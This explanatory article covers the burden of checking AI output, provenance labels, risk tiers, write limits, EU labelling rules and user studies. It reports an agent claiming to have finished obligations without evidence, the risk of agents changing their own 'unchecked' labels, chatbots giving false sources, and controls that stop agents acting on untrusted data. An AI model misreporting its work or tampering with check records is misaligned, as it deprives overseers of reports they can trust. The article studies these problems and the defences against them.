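# Reducing the verification burden in AI systems: provenance labels, risk tiers and limits on unverified writes

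## What the verification burden is and three ways to reduce it

AI systems write code, reports, summaries and database entries much faster than people can check them. Verifying an output means finding out whether it is correct and fit for its use before relying on it, for example by opening the sources behind a summary, running a program, or comparing an invoice with its order. The verification burden is the total time and attention it takes to check AI output, including rechecking after each correction.

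Checking matters more when an AI system is an agent, meaning that it takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. A write is any action that changes stored data, such as a file, a database row, a memory entry or a published page. An unverified write takes effect before any person or reliable automatic test has checked it, so other people and programs may use a wrong value before anyone notices the error.

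Three measures can reduce the verification burden. A provenance label, attached to an output, records its origin, its sources, and who or what checked it, when, and for what. Risk tiers group outputs or actions that get the same amount of checking, so that an organisation can keep its reviewers for work where an uncaught error would do serious harm. Write limits restrict what an agent may change unchecked. Its proposed writes may be held in a staging area, where they have no effect until they pass a check, or the system may prompt a person for approval. All three measures save time, but even a large time saving doesn't necessarily mean that fewer errors get through.

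### The arithmetic of checking

The burden can be written as an identity:

**burden = number of outputs × share checked × time per check + rework**

Rework is the time people spend correcting the errors that checks find and then checking the corrected versions. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a review of AI-assisted software engineering, describes a similar "oversight burden" that covers reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating AI output.

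According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time needed to check an output depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence is available, how expert the checker is and what is at stake, and it cannot be inferred from the output's length. The share of outputs checked is often lower than official procedure suggests. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure counts people who have ever skipped a check, so it does not show what fraction of outputs go unchecked.

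Suppose a team receives 400 AI outputs a week, and 5% of them (20) contain an error. Reviewers spend six minutes checking each output and catch 80% of the errors (their detection rate). Each caught error takes 15 minutes to correct and six more to recheck. Each week, checking takes 40 hours and rework takes 5.6 hours. The other four errors escape, meaning that they pass every check and take effect. The table shows variations on this hypothetical case.

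| Arrangement | Outputs checked | Minutes per check | Checking (hours) | Rework (hours) | Burden (hours) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything checked | 400 of 400 | 6 | 40.0 | 5.6 | 45.6 | 4 |
| Labels, same detection rate | 400 of 400 | 3 | 20.0 | 4.8 | 24.8 | 4 |
| Labels, detection rate falls to 60% | 400 of 400 | 3 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 8 |
| Tiers, only 100 high-stakes outputs checked | 100 of 400 | 6 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 16 |
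| Write limits remove 100 outputs | 300 of 300 | 6 | 30.0 | 4.2 | 34.2 | 3 |

Labels mainly reduce the time per check, because a reviewer who can see the sources doesn't have to look for them. They can also lower the share checked by showing that someone has already done a check, so a second person doesn't repeat it. Tiers reduce the share checked. Write limits reduce the number of outputs that need a check. They also reduce rework, because an error that stays in a staging area needs one correction, while an error in a shared record may have to be traced through everything that people and programs have copied from it. The table leaves out one drawback of write limits, which is that the 100 writes the agent may no longer make either go back to a person or go undone.

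In the two rows for labels, the burden falls from 24.8 hours to 23.6 if reviewers trust the label and look less carefully, because they spend no time correcting the errors they miss. A manager who watched only the hours would prefer this arrangement, even though it lets twice as many errors through. If each missed error later takes somebody one hour to deal with, the total becomes 31.6 hours with the less careful review and 28.8 with the more careful one. That extra work often falls to people elsewhere. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, clients and colleagues among those who end up correcting AI output that its producer did not verify, and its central claim is that the costs of AI need counting across the whole workflow.

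A one-off cut in checking only postpones overload if output keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the condition that volume times reviewer time per item must not exceed the reviewer time available. When it does, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Undetected errors then rise with volume, while the institution can respond only to the errors it detects. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load postpones it by only 11.4 years. On the same assumptions, the tiers in the table, which cut the checks to a quarter, would postpone it by a little over five years. In Naito's model, a cap on the number of submissions works better because it changes the rate of growth. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and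 the argument concerns places where anyone may submit, such as patent offices and scientific journals, whereas a company can slow down its own agents.

### Why checking is hard work

Feigh (2026) argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* that checking AI output is a substantial task in its own right. Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids, points out that someone who makes a thing usually knows when it is done, or at least good enough, while someone who checks it has no such stopping point. The checker must decide what to check and how, without knowing whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it might take. Fluent prose offers few clues, since good and bad output sound equally confident.

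Feigh compares the task to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same is true of checking AI output, a more accurate system could make each error take longer to find. Suppose the error rate in the example above fell from 5% to 1%, and the detection rate fell from 80% to 50% because reviewers had stopped expecting to find anything. The team would be better off, since it would miss only two errors a week instead of four. But in 40 hours of checking it would catch two errors instead of 16, which is 20 hours per error instead of two and a half. Reviewers feel this because a check that finds nothing wrong leaves no visible progress. Feigh also cites earlier work on automated decision systems in which people grew less vigilant when the automation usually performed well.

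Finding an error is discouraging because people then have to correct it and recheck the work. Feigh cites research showing that the more work it takes to fix a mistake people have identified, the less likely they are to fix it. Feigh also cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been faster. Today's tools are far stronger, and Feigh does not claim a universal verification "tax". The trial's more lasting lesson may be that people are poor judges of how they spend their time.

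Users may also be responsible for a result they have little authority over. Feigh draws on Woods (1985), whose *Cognitive Technologies* describes a hypothetical computer consultant that gathers data through its user and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle may overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind and expected people to escape it badly, either by always finding grounds to reject the output or by giving up their own judgement because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious. A conscientious user could work out an independent answer and compare the two, but that means doing the whole job again.

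### Cheap production, expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this imbalance into an economic model. They rank tasks from easy to hard to automate and give each task two costs. The cost of automating task *i* is

c_A(i) = i / K,

where K stands for computing power and reusable knowledge. The cost of verifying it is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where w is the wage of the person checking, t(i) is the time until the world reveals whether the output was right, and S is the checker's accumulated experience. For a compiler error t is a matter of milliseconds; for a venture capital investment it is years. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task and leaves the cost of verifying where it was.

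A firm automates a task when c_A falls below the human wage, and it can afford to check the result when c_H falls below its verification budget. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are dangerous because competition pushes firms to automate them anyway. As K grows without limit, agents can do every task cheaply, but human experience and the checking budget still limit the verifiable share. That share may even shrink, because people gain experience by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs lowers S. If wages stay the same, a fall of one fifth in S raises the cost of verifying by a quarter.

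Much of this follows from the definitions. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), as machine execution. Verification in their model is therefore whatever still needs a person, so it is no surprise that it stays expensive. In a real office, though, turning a human check into a reliable automatic test is one of the best ways to reduce the burden. In the model, audit trails and provenance logs can still lower c_H by shortening the wait to learn whether an output was right. Catalini and colleagues are more suspicious of using AI to check AI, since two systems with the same blind spots can pass the same errors, but they assume a large penalty for this and do not measure it.

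### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

Software engineering offers the best measurements, because code repositories log who proposed and who reviewed each change. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang from more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimate that AI tools, including autonomous agents, cumulatively increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but releases by only 30%. Review could explain much of that gap, but so could testing, integration or a lack of demand for more software.

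*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, which its author submits for review before merging it. The company put no limit on spending for its commercial AI coding tools and gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

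He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person first used the tools. They then compared this change with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. The estimates use the 564 developers with at least three active months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in January to April 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to adoption and continued use. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so they cannot separate AI's effect from other causes with these data. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

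The company had only one organisation-wide data series on reviewing, so these figures show a trend without a comparison group. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

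For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Each person was writing about as many considered reviews as before, and nearly all the additional pull requests were approved without comment or left to machines. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The careful reviews didn't get quicker either. Among merged pull requests with a written human review, the slowest tenth took 63 hours or more from first commit to merge before volume rose sharply. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

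*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) had described such a drift in theory. It argues that past a certain volume, reviewers can still formally approve changes but no longer have time to understand them, so they fall back on signals such as a passed automatic test. Adding more tests then makes the problem worse, since a test result is quicker to read than code. The silent approvals fit this account but do not prove it, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say. AI-authored pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, which is some evidence against it.

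Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though one would expect more bad changes to get through with so much less human review. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few bad changes, or the automated reviewers caught them instead.

Reverts may also be a poor measure of quality, because a revert happens only after somebody has noticed a fault, traced it to a particular change and chosen to undo that change instead of patching it. The count misses dormant defects, service failures that engineers repair some other way, and code that merely becomes harder to maintain. The share of changes reverted also gets diluted as volume grows. He and colleagues looked for follow-up repairs as well. After an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than to open a new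 feature there, but they treat this as only suggestive because they had no records of which files changed. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the data cannot show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they cannot rule out slower damage.

By April 2026, about a third of this company's changes received no human review, and it is impossible to tell from its records whether those changes needed it. Provenance labels, risk tiers and write limits let an organisation choose which work to leave unchecked before a backlog forces it to skip checks. All three depend on knowing which checks the organisation can drop without letting more errors through.

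## Labelling outputs with their origin and whether they were checked

Without a provenance label, a reviewer has only the output to judge by. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents involving chatbots and agents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can count under several. It codes 224 of them, about a third, as "unclear provenance". In these cases people couldn't tell where information came from, whether the system had generated or retrieved it, or whether a human had checked it.

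In 184 of the 224 incidents, a person took part at every step, and the system typically gave a piece of content a false source. For example, ChatGPT produced bylined Guardian articles that the newspaper had never published. In the other 40, the system did more of the work alone, and people saw only the finished product. For example, Amazon created listings for independent retailers by scraping their websites without their knowledge, and shoppers couldn't tell that the retailers hadn't written or approved the listings. The incidents come from two public repositories of reported cases, so they don't show how often unclear provenance occurs in ordinary use.

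### Choosing the unit

The designer of a label first has to decide how much material one label covers.

| Unit | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Short texts that one person checks in one sitting | Any edit cancels the check of the whole text |
| Claim | Reports and summaries | Misses errors that arise between claims |
| Database row | Invoices, contacts, measurements | One row may mix values from several sources |
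| Line of code | Tracing who or what wrote it | A line rarely works or fails alone |

Suppose a report contains 60 claims and each takes two minutes to check. If the whole report has one label, editing a single claim means rechecking all 60, which takes two hours, whereas labelling each claim separately reduces this to two minutes. That saving assumes the edit doesn't affect other claims. If an editor changes the definition of "customer" on page one, an unedited figure on page nine may become wrong. A claim's label should therefore list the other claims it depends on as well as its outside sources.

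A sensible default is to label the smallest unit that a checker can judge on its own. Origin and check status may need labels on different units. In software, a tool can record the origin of each line, but reviewers and tests check a whole pull request, so the check status belongs on the pull request.

### Choosing the fields

Six fields cover most needs. The first three describe the item's history and the last three make up its check status.

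| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The person, AI system or instrument that produced the item | Drafting assistant, version 3.1 |
| Sources | The exact versions the item draws on | Repair-call log, export of 2 November |
| Transformations | What happened between source and output | Counted calls, calculated a percentage |
| Checker | The named person or automatic test | B. Osei |
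| Date | When the check took place | 3 November 2026 |
| Scope | What the checker compared with what, and what the check left out | Both counts against the log, but not the log itself |

Labels have to allow "unknown" as an origin, or people will guess. They should also mark unchecked outputs as "unchecked", because an empty field could mean that a program lost the information. The scope of a check takes the most effort to record, since only the checker knows it. A short menu helps, with options such as "figures match the source" or "cited documents exist and support the claim".

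### Who attaches the label

Software should fill in every field of the label that it can. In the earlier example of 400 outputs a week, labelling by hand at one minute per output would take 6.7 hours, a third of the 20 hours of checking that the labels saved.

Software can also set the origin more reliably if it uses the channel the data arrived on (the account, database connection or upload form). If a supplier emails an invoice marked "approved by finance", the correct origin is "external email", because anyone can type those words and a language model can generate them. AI systems also make false statements about origin. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an incident in which the chatbot Grok called a fabricated image of a train attack "a genuine photo". Origin tracking typically begins when a system takes in data, as the AI startup Cleanlab notes in RAND's *Data Provenance*.

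However, the channel shows only where the text last came from. If a colleague emails a paragraph pasted from a chatbot, software can record the email but not the chatbot. An accurate label would be "email from colleague, earlier origin unknown".

An agent's statement that it has verified its own work should be treated with caution. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) built MATRIX, a record-keeping layer that treats such a statement as a claim that still needs evidence. In one test, an agent reported completing six obligations in a supplier's paperwork but lacked the required evidence for one of them. The ordinary workflow accepted the report and closed the job, while MATRIX kept the unsupported task open. Salas created the gap deliberately and ran the comparison only three times, so the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often agents make unsupported claims.

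An agent must not be able to edit the label that records whether its output was checked, since it could then change "unchecked" to "checked". Records that expose later tampering would help, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, found that such records are rarely reported.

### A complete record in W3C PROV

A standard vocabulary for the history behind a label already exists. The W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the main standards body for the web, has three basic types:

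- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or one version of a sentence.
- An **activity** occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities, as drafting and checking do.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The word is broader here than in the rest of AI, and covers people and organisations as well as software.

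Seven core relations connect them. Suppose an analyst named Ruiz asks an AI assistant to draft a sentence for a city's report on its heating network, and a colleague named Osei checks it. The full record, in a simplified notation, could look like this:

```
ENTITIES
log-1        repair calls, September and October; export of 2 Nov 2026
sentence-1   "Repair calls fell 12% in October, from 250 to 220."
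result-1     outcome: correct
             scope: both counts and the percentage, against log-1
             outside scope: whether log-1 is complete

ACTIVITIES
draft-1      3 Nov 2026, 10:14; counted calls, calculated change
check-1      3 Nov 2026, 11:02 to 11:06

AGENTS
assistant    software, version 3.1
Ruiz         analyst
Osei         checker

RELATIONS
draft-1      used                log-1
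sentence-1   wasGeneratedBy      draft-1
sentence-1   wasDerivedFrom      log-1
sentence-1   wasAttributedTo     assistant
draft-1      wasAssociatedWith   assistant
assistant    actedOnBehalfOf     Ruiz
check-1      used                sentence-1
check-1      used                log-1
check-1      wasAssociatedWith   Osei
result-1     wasGeneratedBy      check-1
```

None of the core relations means "checked", so the record has to treat the check as an activity and its finding as an entity. Each organisation has to decide how checkers record the outcome and scope. Biologists who maintain shared databases solved a similar problem with standard evidence codes.

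Few readers want to see all this, so software can keep the full record and display a short label: "AI draft from the repair-call log. Osei checked both counts and the percentage on 3 November 2026, but not whether the log is complete."

### How labels combine

AI systems often build an output from several sources whose labels differ. The usual rule is that a derived item can be no more trusted than its least trusted input:

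**trust(output) ≤ the lowest of trust(source 1), trust(source 2), …, trust(source n)**

Suppose the heating report also contains this sentence: "The city paid £300 per repair call, 25% less than the national average." It draws on three sources:

| Source | Content | Check status |
|---|---|---|
| Repair-call log | 220 calls in October | Checked |
| Payment ledger | £66,000 spent on repairs in October | Checked |
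| A contractor's website | National average of £400 per call | Unchecked |

The sentence as a whole is unchecked because the comparison depends on the contractor's figure. If each claim is labelled separately, the first half can be labelled "checked" once somebody has checked the division, since the £300 depends only on the log and the ledger. The reviewer then has one figure left to trace instead of three. Checking the sentence against the website would show only that the assistant copied the £400 correctly. To upgrade the comparison's label, someone has to establish that £400 is the national average.

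The rule gives only an upper limit on reliability. If the two checked sources each have a 95% chance of being right and the website has an 80% chance, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 72% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80). The assistant can also make mistakes, so an output built entirely from checked sources still starts out unchecked.

As outputs draw on more sources, strict use of the rule marks almost all of them as unchecked. If each source has a 90% chance of having passed a check, the chance that all ten sources behind an output passed is only about 35%. People may then start to ignore the warning. Labelling smaller units, such as individual claims, helps because each one depends on fewer sources.

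What counts as an input also matters. In a W3C example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish what influenced an AI agent's output from what supports it. A false memory entry can cause an action without supporting it. If a checked document fully supports a claim, an unchecked document that agrees with it is no reason to trust the claim less.

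A label for readers should be based on the sources the claim depends on, but a rule to stop an agent from acting on bad data should cover everything the agent read, because nobody can reliably tell from the outside which passages influenced a language model.

Labels also have to change when the text is edited, because an edit cancels any earlier check. PROV handles this well by treating each version as a separate entity. If an editor changes "fell 12%" to "fell sharply because of new pipes", the result is sentence-2, a revision of sentence-1. Osei's result still belongs to sentence-1, and sentence-2 is unchecked until someone checks it. An organisation might exempt changes to spelling and layout, but software should compare the versions to decide which edits qualify, since an editor may not notice that moving a comma changed the meaning.

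When a source changes, such as when the city corrects the repair log, every claim that depends on it needs to be checked again. Salas tested this by changing a rule partway through a small artificial workflow. Over three runs, the version without dependency records repeated 18 tasks and the version with them repeated three. Both ended up consistent with the new rule. The records reduced work here without letting more errors through, but a missing dependency would have left an outdated result in place with a label that looked valid.

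### Enforcing the rules on an agent's actions

Information-flow control makes software act on labels, so they don't depend on somebody reading them on a screen. The idea goes back to 1970s computer security research, including Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model. Each piece of data is labelled with a level, any result computed from several pieces takes on their combined restrictions, and the system compares levels before it lets data reach a sensitive destination.

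CaMeL and FIDES apply such labels to the data AI agents handle. Both keep the labels in ordinary software around the language model, so the model cannot override them. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program, tracks where each value in that program came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. FIDES labels data for both trustworthiness and confidentiality and tracks those labels as the agent plans its next steps. A company could use such a system to require that an agent pay only into bank accounts listed in the company's supplier register. If the account number came from an email, the software would stop the payment or ask a person.

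The protection stops an agent from completing some tasks, because the agent sometimes needs untrusted data to decide what to do next. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without these controls. Someone has to do the blocked tasks by hand or approve an exception, and this work is also part of the verification burden.

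The loss can be far greater when a rule doesn't fit the work. One MATRIX rule blocked a decision whenever the case file lacked a required type of document. It worked on Salas's test cases, but in the first trial on artificial files produced outside that setting, it blocked every file, complete or incomplete. The software had applied the rule correctly, but the rule was wrong for those files.

Information-flow control also doesn't detect mistakes in trusted data. If a clerk mistypes an account number in the supplier register, the payment goes through, because the number came from an approved source.

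### What Article 50, the code of practice and C2PA require

Whether AI made a text is separate from whether anyone checked it, because an expert can check an AI draft line by line and a person can write a sentence that nobody checks. The European rules on marking AI content, in force since August 2026, concern whether AI made it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Professional users, whom the Act calls deployers, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). Fines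 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude source code and communication between machines from the marking duty. Deployers also don't have to label texts that stay inside an organisation, because the Commission does not count these as published. Much of the AI output that employees have to check therefore needs no visible label under Article 50.

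The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) provides the technical detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission. Providers that sign generally apply at least two kinds of mark, such as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text needs only one because it cannot carry metadata, and texts of under 200 tokens (about 150 words) need no watermark. Deployers show an "AI" icon or an equivalent label. The code states that this label informs people about artificial origin and does not address whether the content is trustworthy.

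The leading standard for signed metadata is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, considers it the only technology that meets the code's criteria, although the code doesn't name it. A C2PA record lists how a file was made and which tools edited it, ties that list to the file's exact contents, and carries a digital signature. The signature lets software detect later changes and identify the signer, but it cannot show that a caption is true. Publishers could add metadata describing a review, but C2PA does not require one.

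In its one provision on checking, Article 50 lets deployers leave a public-interest text unlabelled if a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it. The European Commission says reviewers must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count. Any substantive AI edit after sign-off cancels the exception, the same rule that PROV enforces by keeping versions separate.

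A reader who sees no AI label on a news article therefore can't tell whether a person wrote it, a competent editor fact-checked an AI draft, or the publisher ignored the law. Paul, Weiss note that publishers who rely on the exception must document their review process, so the publisher may have evidence of a check that the reader doesn't see. An organisation that wants its labels to show whether an output was checked has to add that information itself. The Commission's definition of human review would be a reasonable minimum scope for the check.

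### How labels fail

Labels get lost when people copy text, because someone who pastes a paragraph from a labelled report into an email usually takes only the words. A watermark in the choice of words survives plain copying better than metadata does, but paraphrasing can remove it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* points out. A watermark also doesn't show whether the text was checked. An organisation can keep the full record in a database and put a link to it in the copied text. If the link goes missing, software should set the label to "unknown" and treat the text as unchecked. The same applies when an agent copies text into its memory, where a lost label may affect many later tasks.

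Summaries can hide the original source. An assistant may summarise a news article that itself summarises a company's press release, and cite only the article. If three articles rest on the same press release, the reader sees three sources and may take their agreement as confirmation. Labels should keep the whole chain of sources and show the earliest known source next to the latest. With code, the origin is often lost at the first step. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a class action alleging that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduces open-source code without attribution. Once a developer accepts such a suggestion, nothing in the code base records whether the tool wrote or copied it, or which licence applies.

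A label that reads only "verified" can do more harm than no label. In the earlier example of a team with 400 outputs a week and 20 errors, suppose half the errors are wrong figures and half are faulty citations. A reviewer who checks everything catches 80% of the errors and misses four. A reviewer who checks only the figures catches eight and misses 12. If both mark their work "verified", colleagues can't tell which check was done, and those who receive the second batch have no reason to look at the citations. Checking only the figures might take three minutes per output instead of six, which would save 20 hours a week but let through three times as many errors. The label "Figures match the ledger; citations unchecked" takes a few more seconds to write and shows the next reader what still needs checking, although only experiments with readers can show how many would check it.

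## Whether labels and source links help people find errors

A label or link reduces errors only if somebody acts on it. To test this, researchers give people AI output that contains known errors and vary the labels or links shown with it. They can then measure what share of the errors people find, how long they take, and how often they accept a wrong answer from the AI system, which is called overreliance. Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the output, but trust can fall without anyone finding more errors.

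### How often readers open the links

Few people using web search open the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing records and found that people clicked a cited source on just 1% of visits to result pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. Chatbot users check sources more often, but still infrequently. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users were the most active, with a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Users' satisfaction stayed high even on systems whose references were less accurate.

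People open far more of the evidence when it is on the same screen as the AI's output. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged claims with an AI prediction and the evidence documents side by side. About two-thirds opened every document, whereas in earlier studies only 10–28% of people clicked on links. However, the participants' task was to check facts, which may also have made them more careful.

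People may also click on sources more when someone is watching them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and clicked on sources at a rate of 64%. The rate was 26% in the online experiment that followed. The tasks also differed, but a company that tests its labels by watching a few volunteers should expect people to use them less after the test.

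### How many more errors people find with links

Kim and colleagues' online experiment measured both error detection and time. Each of 308 US adults answered eight difficult yes/no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and saw an answer to each from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The detection rate is the share of Theta's wrong answers that participants rejected, which equals their accuracy on those questions because each had only two possible answers.

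| Shown with Theta's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Minutes per wrong answer | Minutes per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Both | 23.1% | 79.9% | 1.44 | 1.30 |

Sources raised the detection rate by ten percentage points, but people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Even people who opened one answered correctly only 37% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open a source.

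Links also made people more confident in their answers. When Theta was wrong, average confidence in the final answer was 4.9 on a seven-point scale without sources and 5.4 with them, although most of those final answers were wrong. The sources were all real and relevant. Kim and colleagues did not test fake or irrelevant ones, which they warn could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Whether links are worth the time they take depends on how often the AI is wrong, because people also spend time on the links under right answers. If the figures in the table held for 400 answers, 20 of them wrong, links would add about 82 minutes of work, and people would reject two more wrong answers and accept about 24 more right ones. Accepting more right answers may be the larger benefit, since each needless rejection creates work. But the figures may not hold at that error rate, because Theta was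 wrong half the time and people may open fewer links when errors are rare.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) presents SymGen, a method in which a language model inserts references to a data table as it writes, so that readers can hover over a number to see which cell it came from. In an experiment, sixty paid annotators each checked four summaries of basketball games against the statistics, two with these links and two without. They found errors equally often either way, but with the links they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident.

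The researchers created the errors in this experiment by swapping one reference for another with a similar value, so a sentence might give the wrong player's score. The number matched the linked cell, but it was the wrong cell for the sentence. These links neither caused annotators to miss more errors nor helped them find more, even though anyone who checked where a link led could have seen the mismatch.

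In the earlier example of 400 outputs a week, labels halved the time per check. If they cut that time by 20%, the burden would fall from 45.6 hours to about 37 instead of 25, and four errors would still go undetected.

How links are made also affects their accuracy. When three of the researchers inspected SymGen's links, over 99% pointed to the right cell. Software that added links afterwards, by searching the table for matching numbers, got fewer than half right. Such software can easily make a plausible link to the wrong cell, because the same number often appears in several cells.

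More detailed source links do not necessarily lead people to edit more. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches them to claims and evidence in scientific papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answer left out. They asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words each, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the relevant passage.

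Participants' average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of seven when PaperTrail replaced ordinary citations. Yet they left about as much of the draft unchanged (a similarity score of 0.75, compared with 0.73). Average clicks rose from 8.3 to 12.5, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour. Over half the participants complained of too little time, because they were advised to spend about 20 minutes per draft and the system responded slowly. However, the amount of editing is a poor measure of checking, since anyone who checks a correct sentence has no reason to change it. One participant asked the system several questions to verify the text but changed nothing. The experiment did not count the errors people found, so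 it does not show whether PaperTrail helps people find them.

### Explanations and highlighting

An explanation is quicker to read than a source, but it comes from the system that may have made the mistake. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations lowered the detection rate from 21.8% to 17.2%. Adding an explanation to sources lowered it from 31.8% to 23.1%, which removed most of the benefit of the sources.

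Explanations also led people to accept more right answers, so whether to include them depends on how accurate the AI is. By the figures in the table, sources alone produce more correct final answers if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation produce more, even though people also accept more of the AI's wrong answers. Most current systems would be well above 57% on everyday questions. An organisation that wants the most correct answers would then include the explanation, while one more concerned about a rare but serious error might leave it out.

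In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the size of the payment all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

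Kim and colleagues' data fit this account. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could catch that error by dividing the two numbers. People rejected wrong answers 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it was consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, other differences between the questions could explain the gap. If the pattern is real, explanations will help less as models become more consistent, because the remaining errors will be harder to spot from the explanation alone.

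Highlighting shows readers where to look. Martin-Boyle and colleagues review earlier laboratory studies, including one in which highlighting based on the AI's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often took time, and it did not reliably help people judge when to rely on the AI. A highlight that makes readers doubt right answers as well as wrong ones adds to the verification burden.

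*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger version that marks errors in red, as a second AI agent might after checking the first one's work. Ninety people rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One group of 30 saw only the statements, another also saw the program code and its results, and a third saw the steps of the analysis, with the errors in red.

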